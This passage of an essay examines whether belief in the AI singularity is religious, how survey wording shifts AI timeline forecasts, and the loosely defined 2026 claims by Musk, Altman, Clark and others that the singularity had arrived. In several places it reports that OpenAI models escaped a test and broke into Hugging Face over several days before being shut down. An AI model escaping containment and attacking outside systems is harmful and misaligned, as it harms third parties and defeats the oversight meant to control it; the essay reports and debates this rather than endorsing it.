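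Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence of religious influence. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites and workers offered flowers. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Geraci suggests that this belief helped people welcome robots into ordinary life. He finds that the dream of escaping the body is less prominent in Japanese books on robotics than in American ones, which we wouldn't expect if technology alone had produced it. However, Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. Geraci and Robinson also report Syed Mustafa Ali's criticism that Geraci's account ignores the history and politics of race and colonialism.

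For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci looked for believers as well as texts, interviewing roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where many of the older staff had known Moravec, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. In his survey of robotics hobbyists, 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind, though this does not show that they believed it. He accepts that robotics research does not depend on these promises, but argues that they matter because they influence money and policy. He points out that the United States Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology research programme.

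### Looking for believers

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied what people say to each other about AI. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain and counted 50 to 60 people on the busier day, mostly young men studying philosophy or science. One speaker argued that we have a strong duty to abolish suffering by redesigning human nature. In the discussion, people spoke of a future among the stars in which humans might no longer have a recognisably human shape.

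Singler also followed LessWrong, where in 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the idea badly frightened a few readers. It closely resembles the idea of hell, although Roko reached it through decision theory and most users seem to have rejected it. Geraci and Robinson summarise Singler's view as being that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear.

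In another study, Singler collected a small set of tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". People used it when a platform showed them something they liked, when their own posts spread widely, or when an app offered them good work. She concluded that many people think about AI in an implicitly religious way. The tweets are good evidence that religious language survives in a supposedly secular setting, but they provide little evidence about the singularity. These algorithms rank posts and assign jobs, and someone can feel blessed by one without expecting it ever to become intelligent.

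Singler does not intend the word "religion" as an insult. She tells Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that it should not be "a dirty word". She thinks people who dismiss religion miss what believers have learned from discussing the same large questions for thousands of years.

A few people have founded actual churches. The best-known AI church is Way of the Future, which Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, set up in California in 2015 to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil-rights charity. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests that the church was not very active. Levandowski reopened it in 2023 and claimed that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it, which is about the Sunday attendance of one American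 megachurch.

The Turing Church wants to help humanity create God through technology. According to SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster, it has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter, but no altar or steeple. One person could run the server, page and newsletter, so these groups show that someone can make a religion out of the singularity, but not that many people have.

Michael Latzer thinks that a "techno-religion" is emerging, and SRF cites a survey he led as evidence that this kind of faith has spread far beyond Silicon Valley. In *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025) asked 1,078 Swiss internet users whether there will one day be general-purpose AI superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life. Forty-five per cent agreed, 28 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent didn't know. SRF reported the result as belief in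 a future superintelligence, while the researchers used the term AGI.

But agreeing with the statement is only a forecast, and 60 per cent of the people surveyed thought the effect on humanity would be negative, while only 17 per cent thought it would be positive. Another question came closer to measuring belief in salvation. Just 8 per cent thought that technologies combining computing, biology, nanotechnology and cognitive science could solve almost all of society's problems, down from 13 per cent two years earlier.

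Latzer and colleagues also measured what they call digital everyday religion. They found that 25 per cent of people begin and end the day with their favourite digital services, and that 23 per cent feel a "higher instance" controls what those services suggest to them. Both figures are hard to interpret, because the first may simply reflect habit and the company that runs a service does control what it suggests. The 8 to 16 per cent who reported transcendent experiences while using these services are a better sign of something religious, though not necessarily of any belief about the future of AI.

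### Faith without evidence

Some philosophers also charge that people believe in the singularity more firmly than the evidence allows. In a 2012 essay, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues called such believers fideists, people who rely on faith instead of argument. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are important events, remote in time, that nobody alive has seen. Christian philosophers have at least tried to establish the miracles by reason or testimony. Bringsjord and his colleagues argued that no adequate argument of either kind exists for the singularity, so its believers compare badly with orthodox Christians.

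They mainly attacked Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will exist. If human minds can perform computations that no ordinary computer can, then an AI running on an ordinary computer could never match us. Nobody has ruled this out, so the premise is uncertain, and Bringsjord and his colleagues hold that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

Bringsjord and his colleagues are right that the premise is uncertain, but Chalmers had claimed only that it was more likely than not. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has no proof either, and we don't say she is relying on faith. Readers in an online discussion, *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, also objected that Bringsjord set out to rebut the arguments for the singularity, and someone who relies on a bad argument is mistaken rather than a fideist.

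Vinge replied in the same volume that pure reason has little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for new technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He admitted that some enthusiasts might be "somewhat fideistic", meaning that they rely on faith more than reason. He did not mind, because he thought that without such people we would have fewer failures but would lose or delay many innovations.

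The charge was also stronger in 2012 than it is now. Bringsjord and his colleagues had proposed a milestone that machines had not reached, writing a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. AI systems now do this routinely. That does not show that an intelligence explosion will follow, but people who expect one can now cite evidence.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, criticised the hope of living for ever as software, which she called technological supernaturalism. Suppose a computer runs a perfect copy of your mind after you die. If the copy is you, then a second copy made at the same moment has an equal claim to be you. But the two copies are different people, who may lead different lives, so you can't be identical to both. Proudfoot argued that making only one copy would not help, since its claim would be no better than a second copy's would have been.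 The British philosopher Derek Parfit had suggested that leaving such a copy might be about as good as ordinary survival even if it isn't you, but a person hoping to escape death may find that disappointing.

Proudfoot suspected that fear of death explains why people accept the idea so readily. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed that the technological hope closely parallels the religious one, but dismissed her argument about copies as "analytic nitpicking" that makes no difference in practice. Her criticism applies to Kurzweil and Moravec but not to Good's argument, and she said that it does not falsify the singularity hypothesis.

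### Eugenics, sects and the end of history

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political criticism of seven movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that followers are building AGI to bring about a utopia while neglecting the harm that AI does to people now. SRF describes the movements as quasi-religious and adds that some followers value the survival of digital copies of people more than the survival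 of biological people.

Some of the historical links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wanted a religion without God and was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Cosmism goes back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who taught that people have a duty to use science to resurrect their ancestors. But the acronym can hide important disagreements. Yudkowsky now wants an international halt to work that others it covers are trying to speed up, and an effective altruist who pays for mosquito nets may have no opinion about superintelligence.

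The comparison with religion became more common in 2026 as AI companies warned about their own products. In August, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) compared the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to feuds between splinter sects. It also recalled that Yudkowsky, as a teenager, had called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". A month later, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) applied an idea from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin to AI. The eschaton is the end of the present world. Voegelin accused modern political movements of trying to bring about, by human effort and within history, the final state that Christians expect from God. Gilman thinks that both optimists and pessimists about AI now do the same. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* and a Christian, told him that people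 expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between".

Kelly has a point about the missing middle of slow progress, partial success and ordinary disappointment. But Gilman's diagnosis fits too many people. If both hope and dread are signs of faith, anyone who expects a very large change shows them, including the physicists who warned in 1945 that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation. We would still need to examine their reasons for expecting it.

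In a reply published by The Free Press, a writer who knows many AI researchers says that people at parties around San Francisco joke about "building God", but that none the writer has met mean it literally. The joke is shorthand for a technology much more powerful than social media or the internet. The writer says AI workers tend to be less religious than other Americans and find meaning in their work, as people in demanding jobs often do. The article gives no figures, but this account is consistent with what Geraci found at Carnegie Mellon.

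### Ancestry, attitude and truth

When people call the singularity a religion, they may mean that the idea developed from religious ideas, that some people believe in it the way others believe in a religion, or that it is false. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

The evidence that the idea descends from religion is strong for some versions and weak for others. The physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted that a vast computer at the end of the universe would resurrect everyone, took his term "Omega Point" from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the evidence is mostly that their ideas resemble religious ones and that they grew up in a culture full of Christian ideas. Good cites work on computers, brains and statistics, and his central argument does not depend on theology.

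Whether someone holds the idea religiously depends on the person. Defenders point out that nothing supernatural is involved, which is true of nearly every version of the singularity. That settles the matter under Tylor's definition of religion, but not under Geraci's, which doesn't require the supernatural. Replying that most AI workers worship nothing doesn't help much either, because people can be wrong about whether they are religious. Geraci cites the scholar Ian Reader, who was regularly told by Japanese people that Japanese religion no longer existed, although religious ideas and activities remained part of their culture. But a critic who treats every denial as evidence of faith makes the charge impossible to refute.

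Believers often revise their predictions, which weakens another defence against the religious label, that forecasters can revise their dates but believers can't revise a revelation. In the 1840s the American preacher William Miller convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return, and his followers settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing visible happened, some of them decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 sets no threshold for what counts as the singularity, so its supporters could also keep the date and reinterpret the event.

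A better test is whether people say in advance what would change their minds, and then change them. Vinge named signs that would count against a singularity. Good came to fear the machine he had once wanted built quickly, and Yudkowsky gave up his early confidence that a superintelligence would be ethical. Neither man waited for a date to pass before changing his mind. This doesn't rule out a religious attitude, since people also change their minds about God, but it makes blind faith a poor description of these three men.

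Showing that the idea is false requires separate evidence, because a forecast can originate in religion or fiction and still be correct. Geraci says his concern with these beliefs does not depend on whether their predictions are accurate.

A religious motive can still be a reason to give less weight to what someone says. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance of a singularity this century, and an engineer tells you one is coming. If he would say so 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 50 per cent. But if the hope of immortality would make him say so 70 per cent of the time even when it was false, you should raise it only to about 22 per cent. His hope is not a reason to lower your estimate below the original 20 per cent.

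If people hoped a singularity would save them, they might tend to predict one shortly before they expected to die. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a large collection of AI predictions and found no clear sign of it. Motives also matter more when we can't check the evidence ourselves, as when Anthropic kept much of what METR saw secret.

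Cosmologists once faced a similar suspicion. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, rejected the theory and suspected that its supporters liked it because it resembled the creation story in Genesis. The resemblance was real, but most astronomers accepted the theory after 1965, when two radio astronomers reported the faint radiation it had predicted, coming from every part of the sky.

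## How the wording of surveys changes the forecasts

An engineer may predict a singularity because he hopes for one. Surveying thousands of researchers reduces the influence of any one person's hopes, but a small change in the wording of a question can still move the forecast by decades.

The best-known surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group in California that ran its first in 2016. It published the fourth in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, by 2042. For machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

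### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 edition of the survey, describes two milestones that seem nearly equivalent. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, participants were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

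A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, such as examining patients, planning operations and cutting. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the whole occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but in every edition of the survey researchers have forecast it for much later.

| Answers collected | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
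|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and its rivals reached the public, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer. Yet within the 2023 survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the forecast by 69 years, more than five times as much.

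Nobody is sure why the gap is so large. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so no one had to reconcile a date for tasks with a date for occupations. People may also take "task" to mean something short with a clear result, like translating a page, and "occupation" to include years of responsibility, difficult colleagues and unexpected problems.

The questions also differed in what came before them. Participants who dated full automation first considered particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and had to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think harder about jobs that are difficult to automate. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make the forecast earlier, but it could explain a gap of half a century only if participants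 otherwise expected a great deal of disruption.

Commentators sometimes explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives this explanation. Some participants may have read the question that way too, but that reading contradicts the instruction to consider only feasibility.

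All these dates record opinions. For the latest edition of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers expect. They know how their systems work, but none of them has seen machines take over every occupation. One of their forecast dates moved by 13 years in little more than a year, so the earlier date can't have rested on very firm knowledge.

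### Asking for a year or a probability

Comparing tasks with occupations changes several things at once. AI Impacts also ran a cleaner test, in which it described the same event to everyone but randomly varied the question. Some participants estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of having happened. Others estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years.

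Participants asked for the probability within a given time tend to imply later dates than those asked when a given probability will be reached. Participants are assigned a version at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this. One likely reason is that people asked when the chance will reach 90 per cent may assume that it will, whereas people asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero.

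AI Impacts combines both sets of answers into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst first fits a smooth curve to each person's few answers and then merges the curves. Suppose a participant sees a 20 per cent chance of full automation within fifty years and says nothing about later dates. If the chance keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it reaches 50 per cent after 125 years. If instead the event is equally likely to happen in any year in which it has not happened yet, the chance reaches 50 per cent after about 155 years. A forecast for the far end of the century therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve, whereas one for the 2040s stays closer to what people answered.

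The merged curve also hides disagreement among researchers. When AI Impacts announced the results of the 2023 survey, it noted that individuals "disagreed a lot", so a median of 2047 did not mean that most researchers expected HLMI around then.

Questions about danger show a similar effect. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other participants, asked about the same outcome but only as a result of people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland, and in both cases the stated cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

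By 2024 the median for the broader question was also 10 per cent. Yet in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The samples differ, but the results would be compatible even if they didn't, because a person may think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which she sees every day.

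### The intelligence explosion as a survey question

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked researchers how likely a modern version of Good's argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

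In 2023 roughly three in ten researchers called the argument likely or quite likely to be right, about a quarter gave it an even chance, and nearly half called it unlikely or quite unlikely. But the argument is only about what would happen if AI did nearly all research, so a researcher could accept it and still think that AI never will. Another could reject it because she expected progress to become only five times as fast over ten years, which many people would still call an intelligence explosion.

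Other participants answered questions that assumed HLMI already existed. In the 2022 edition, they gave a median 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For machines "vastly better" than humans at all professions, the medians were 10 and 60 per cent. Much of the doubt seems to be about how quickly the change would come. The second question also counted machines as vastly better if they were vastly cheaper, so a machine no cleverer than a good lawyer could qualify if it charged far less. Participants could therefore expect such machines without expecting superintelligence.

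A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 per cent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. People can check a threefold speed-up more easily than the correctness of an argument, although they would still have to agree how to measure six years' worth of progress. The result does not show whether the speed-up would sustain itself.

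### One name, several events

The meaning of HLMI has also changed between surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and respondents estimated an even chance of reaching it by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues changed the definition again, and AI Impacts warned that much of that survey's data was not directly comparable. A chart of HLMI forecasts from all these surveys would combine answers to different questions.

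Forecasts for "AGI" also depend on the wording of the question. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. At the end of July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for "general" AI.

To count as weakly general, a single system must:

- pass a conversation test in which judges try to tell it from a person;
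- score at least 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous pronouns;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The question about general AI requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour conversation test with images and sound, score highly on exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. The system must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari by following the instructions, using robotic hands or something similar.

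These are operational definitions, so people can settle the questions without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But a system could do most of the world's AI research and still fail because it had no robot able to build a toy car. A system that passed every test might also be unable to improve itself. AI systems have long been able to pass some of the tests separately, so the forecast for weakly general AI may partly reflect when somebody will make the effort to test one system on all of them.

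The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more demanding definition, under which AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median forecast was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

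A headline can easily leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. An 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, means only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Without the condition, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving must therefore be later than 2050.

Harder definitions go with later dates on Metaculus, but not when we compare the panel with AI Impacts. The panel's AGI needs to master only non-physical work, while HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and surgery. The panel also answered more than a year later, after much further progress. Both differences would lead us to expect a date earlier than 2042, but the panel gave a later one. The two groups contained different people, and the panel had to predict its own agreement as well as what machines would be able to do. We therefore can't tell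 from two surveys how much of the difference in dates comes from the definition. To measure that, researchers would have to give the competing definitions to random halves of the same group.

The panel's earlier results also led to a dispute over wording. According to a summary in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader objected that the summary misreported a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The meaning of the figure depends on whether experts were judging that a scenario would come true or only that it would be the closest of the three. If AI in 2030 were slightly nearer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one, "rapid" would be the best match even if no AI had written a good novel.

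With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI is already here. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3 per cent (23 people) said it already existed. For recursive self-improvement the figure was 26.2 per cent (27 people), a difference too small to mean much. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system contributing to a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. Today's coding agents could qualify if a reader stresses "contributing", but a reader who stresses "little human involvement" could deny that any such system exists.

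### Surveys that leave out the word

Surveys of AI researchers rarely ask about "the singularity" by name. This is sensible, because one participant might give a date for Good's feedback loop and another for the end of human foresight. But the surveys therefore contain no expert forecast of the singularity. Journalists sometimes present a survey's date as one, much as a Swiss broadcaster turned a question about AGI into one about superintelligence.

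Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, from November 2026, reports the 2047 date for HLMI and then mentions Kurzweil's singularity in 2045. The article does say that the survey gives no date for machines taking control, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that thousands of researchers had roughly confirmed Kurzweil's forecast. If there is an even chance of HLMI by 2047, and a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than humans follow within two years of it, the chance of both is only about 5 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two editions of the survey and assumes that the delay does not depend on the date, and it covers only the emergence of superintelligence. Nobody asked these researchers whether human life would change irreversibly, as Kurzweil's definition requires, or whether the future would become impossible to predict.

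A survey could still usefully ask about "the singularity" without defining it. Researchers could ask one random group when it will happen, and ask other random groups the same question with one of the main definitions each. If the undefined question produced a much wider spread of dates than any of the defined ones, that would suggest that part of the disagreement about the singularity is only about what the word means.

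## How the vagueness affects public debate about AI

In 2026, several of the most powerful people in technology said publicly that the singularity had begun or was close, mostly without explaining what they meant by the word. Many of the experts who contradicted them were using it in a different sense.

### The announcements of 2026

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, more cautiously, that people would one day look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (quoted in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*). Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates the remark to 20 May and adds that Hassabis regarded the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, as a dress rehearsal.

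On 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. In one of these, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three days later Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment."

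The payments company Stripe had already chosen a starting date for the singularity. At its spring conference, its founders Patrick and John Collison announced "day 119 of the singularity", which was 29 April if day 1 was 1 January, according to Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. In a letter to investors in August, Stripe (2026) acknowledged that the term was "fuzzy" but said "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity".

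Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the longest explanation, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. The lecture, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), includes the sentence "The singularity is here." On 22 November, two days after the announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis, Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity (El Cronista, 2026).

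| Who and when | The claim | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, January | We have entered the singularity. | None given |
| Hassabis, May | We are in its foothills. | None given |
| Musk, 22 July | We are in it. | None given |
| Altman, 25 July | We are in it. | Accelerating change and the beginnings of an intelligence explosion, if we go by his 2025 essay |
| Stripe's founders, August | It began on 1 January. | Accelerating change, mainly in the creation of new firms |
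| Clark, October | It began this year. | Accelerating change in science, with AI as the cause |
| Musk, 22 November | Superintelligence has arrived. | Emergence of superintelligence |

In these statements, nobody said that machines were already improving themselves without human help, although many critics set out to deny this. Musk's dates are also hard to reconcile with Vinge's account. Vinge thought superhuman minds would cause the singularity, but Musk announced the singularity in January and superintelligence ten months later.

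### Altman's gentle version

Altman's podcast remark makes more sense beside an essay he wrote a year earlier. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he declared that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He meant that researchers were using AI to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system updating its own code entirely by itself.

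He also described slower loops. AI earns money that pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build other robots. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then run the mines, trucks and factories that produce the next ones. He expected people to adapt to these changes. He wrote that in the 2030s they will still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes".

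The essay's images of an event horizon and a smooth curve fit together badly. A traveller crosses an event horizon at a definite point, but Altman also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly steepens, so nobody could tell from its shape that they had crossed a horizon. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes the curve in almost the same words, and concludes that our sense of being at a critical point is no evidence that we are at one, because people would have that sense anywhere on the curve.

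In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi objects that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. Part of the trouble is that "gentle" can describe either the speed of a change or its result. A slow transition might give people more time to correct mistakes, but it could still end in disaster. Altman's optimism was conditional, since he listed making AI systems reliably follow human wishes as the first problem to solve, but his essay's title doesn't suggest this.

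### Critics who answered another question

Shivam reports how several researchers responded when Business Insider asked them about Altman's remark. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it either. He pointed out that only a month earlier, Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could do a "significant fraction" of the company's research. Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher at the University of Louisville, replied, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

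Russell and Yampolskiy seem to have in mind something like Good's intelligence explosion. Altman concedes most of their point in his essay, where he distinguishes what AI does now from full self-improvement. Bostrom told Business Insider that current systems show the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but can't yet learn continually from experience. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his comparison of them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Bostrom's "first stirrings" and Altman's "larval version" describe much the same stage. Altman and these critics could therefore agree on nearly every fact and disagree only about whether this stage counts as the singularity.

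Other critics said that AI lacks goals. The economist Ajay Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that people set their objectives. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. Good's argument does not require AI to do either. An intelligence explosion could happen with people setting every goal, if they told a machine to design a better machine and told each successor to do the same.

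In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, offer a stricter test. They maintain that "singularity" "has a precise meaning", which they attribute to Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's systems do neither. Once a company has trained a language model, its internal settings are fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was no different afterwards. People have to start another training run to make it more intelligent.

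This shows that a model does not change while it is running. But Good's machines could also design successors, and AI systems now do some of the work of building the next model. Riemer and Peter's stronger reply is that people still start and direct that process.

Their other condition is that machines must exceed human intelligence. But they also argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. If they are right about this, no machine could meet their definition, however much it could do, and Altman's claim would be meaningless rather than false.

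The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took nearly the opposite view of the word from Riemer and Peter. The Week quotes his complaint that the executives should not be taken seriously because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". This criticism was fair to Musk and mostly fair to Altman's podcast remark. But Marcus also wrote that "no matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet". He pointed out that there was no age of abundance, that people could still switch the systems off, and that no system had gone beyond AGI. These points count against the more dramatic senses of the word, but not against the claim Stripe's founders made a few weeks later, which a sharp rise in the number of new firms would be enough to satisfy.

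### Where they really disagreed

In Shivam's account of the replies, only James Barrat, who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. Barrat cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control", while Marcus said that we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". Each is partly right, since OpenAI's models attacked another company over several days and OpenAI was then able to shut them down. Barrat and Marcus disagree about whether people could still shut down a more capable system, and neither the attack nor the shutdown can settle that.

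Bostrom's best-known reply was that we might not notice the crossing. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where someone crosses the event horizon while "everything still seems the same as before". The horizon is a point of no return, and Marcus denies that we have passed one. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass and spin, but nobody has a similar formula for technology. The comparison therefore explains how we could have passed such a point without knowing it, but gives no reason to think that we have.

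Musk's claim of 22 November drew a more direct challenge from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. LeCun replied sarcastically that he had just learned we have superintelligence, yet we still do not have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions. He said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that robots could not match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

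Musk judged AI by its best result, while LeCun judged it by some of its worst. If a superintelligence has to be far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, a single proof, even of the Riemann Hypothesis, is not enough to qualify. LeCun's examples are also a little unfair, since driving and handling objects depend partly on sensors and machinery. His argument is still stronger under the usual definition, because Musk's claim covered nearly every mental task. El Cronista notes that Musk did not name the model he had in mind.

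*SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts agreed on what the test should be but disagreed on the verdict. Their disagreement is more useful than most of those above because more evidence could resolve it.

### From a modest claim to a dramatic one

Clark's lecture shows how a speaker can move between senses of "singularity" without being dishonest. He described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he said that in 2026 AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, helped to design viruses and possible drugs, and operated laboratory equipment. He called these "the first signs" that AI may be able to do science at the frontier, and said we should expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years".

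By Clark's own definition, the cause had appeared in 2026 but the effect was still a forecast. Yet he told his audience that the singularity was here, titled the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, and quoted Vinge's line about a point "where our models must be discarded". A central banker could have left thinking that economic models no longer worked, when the evidence was that AI had become very useful in several sciences.

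Anthropic itself has been more reserved. Shivam quotes its statement that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and reports its view that models are still much worse than people at choosing their own goals. This is consistent with Clark's view, since science could speed up a good deal while people kept choosing the goals.

Journalists also changed the claims when they retold them. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman thought humanity had passed the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself", although his essay had described only a larval form of self-improvement. Later, Kahn quoted Stripe's letter as saying that "the world had entered the singularity". The founders had written "we decided", so they were choosing a date for their own planning. The altered quotation presented their choice as a discovery about the world.

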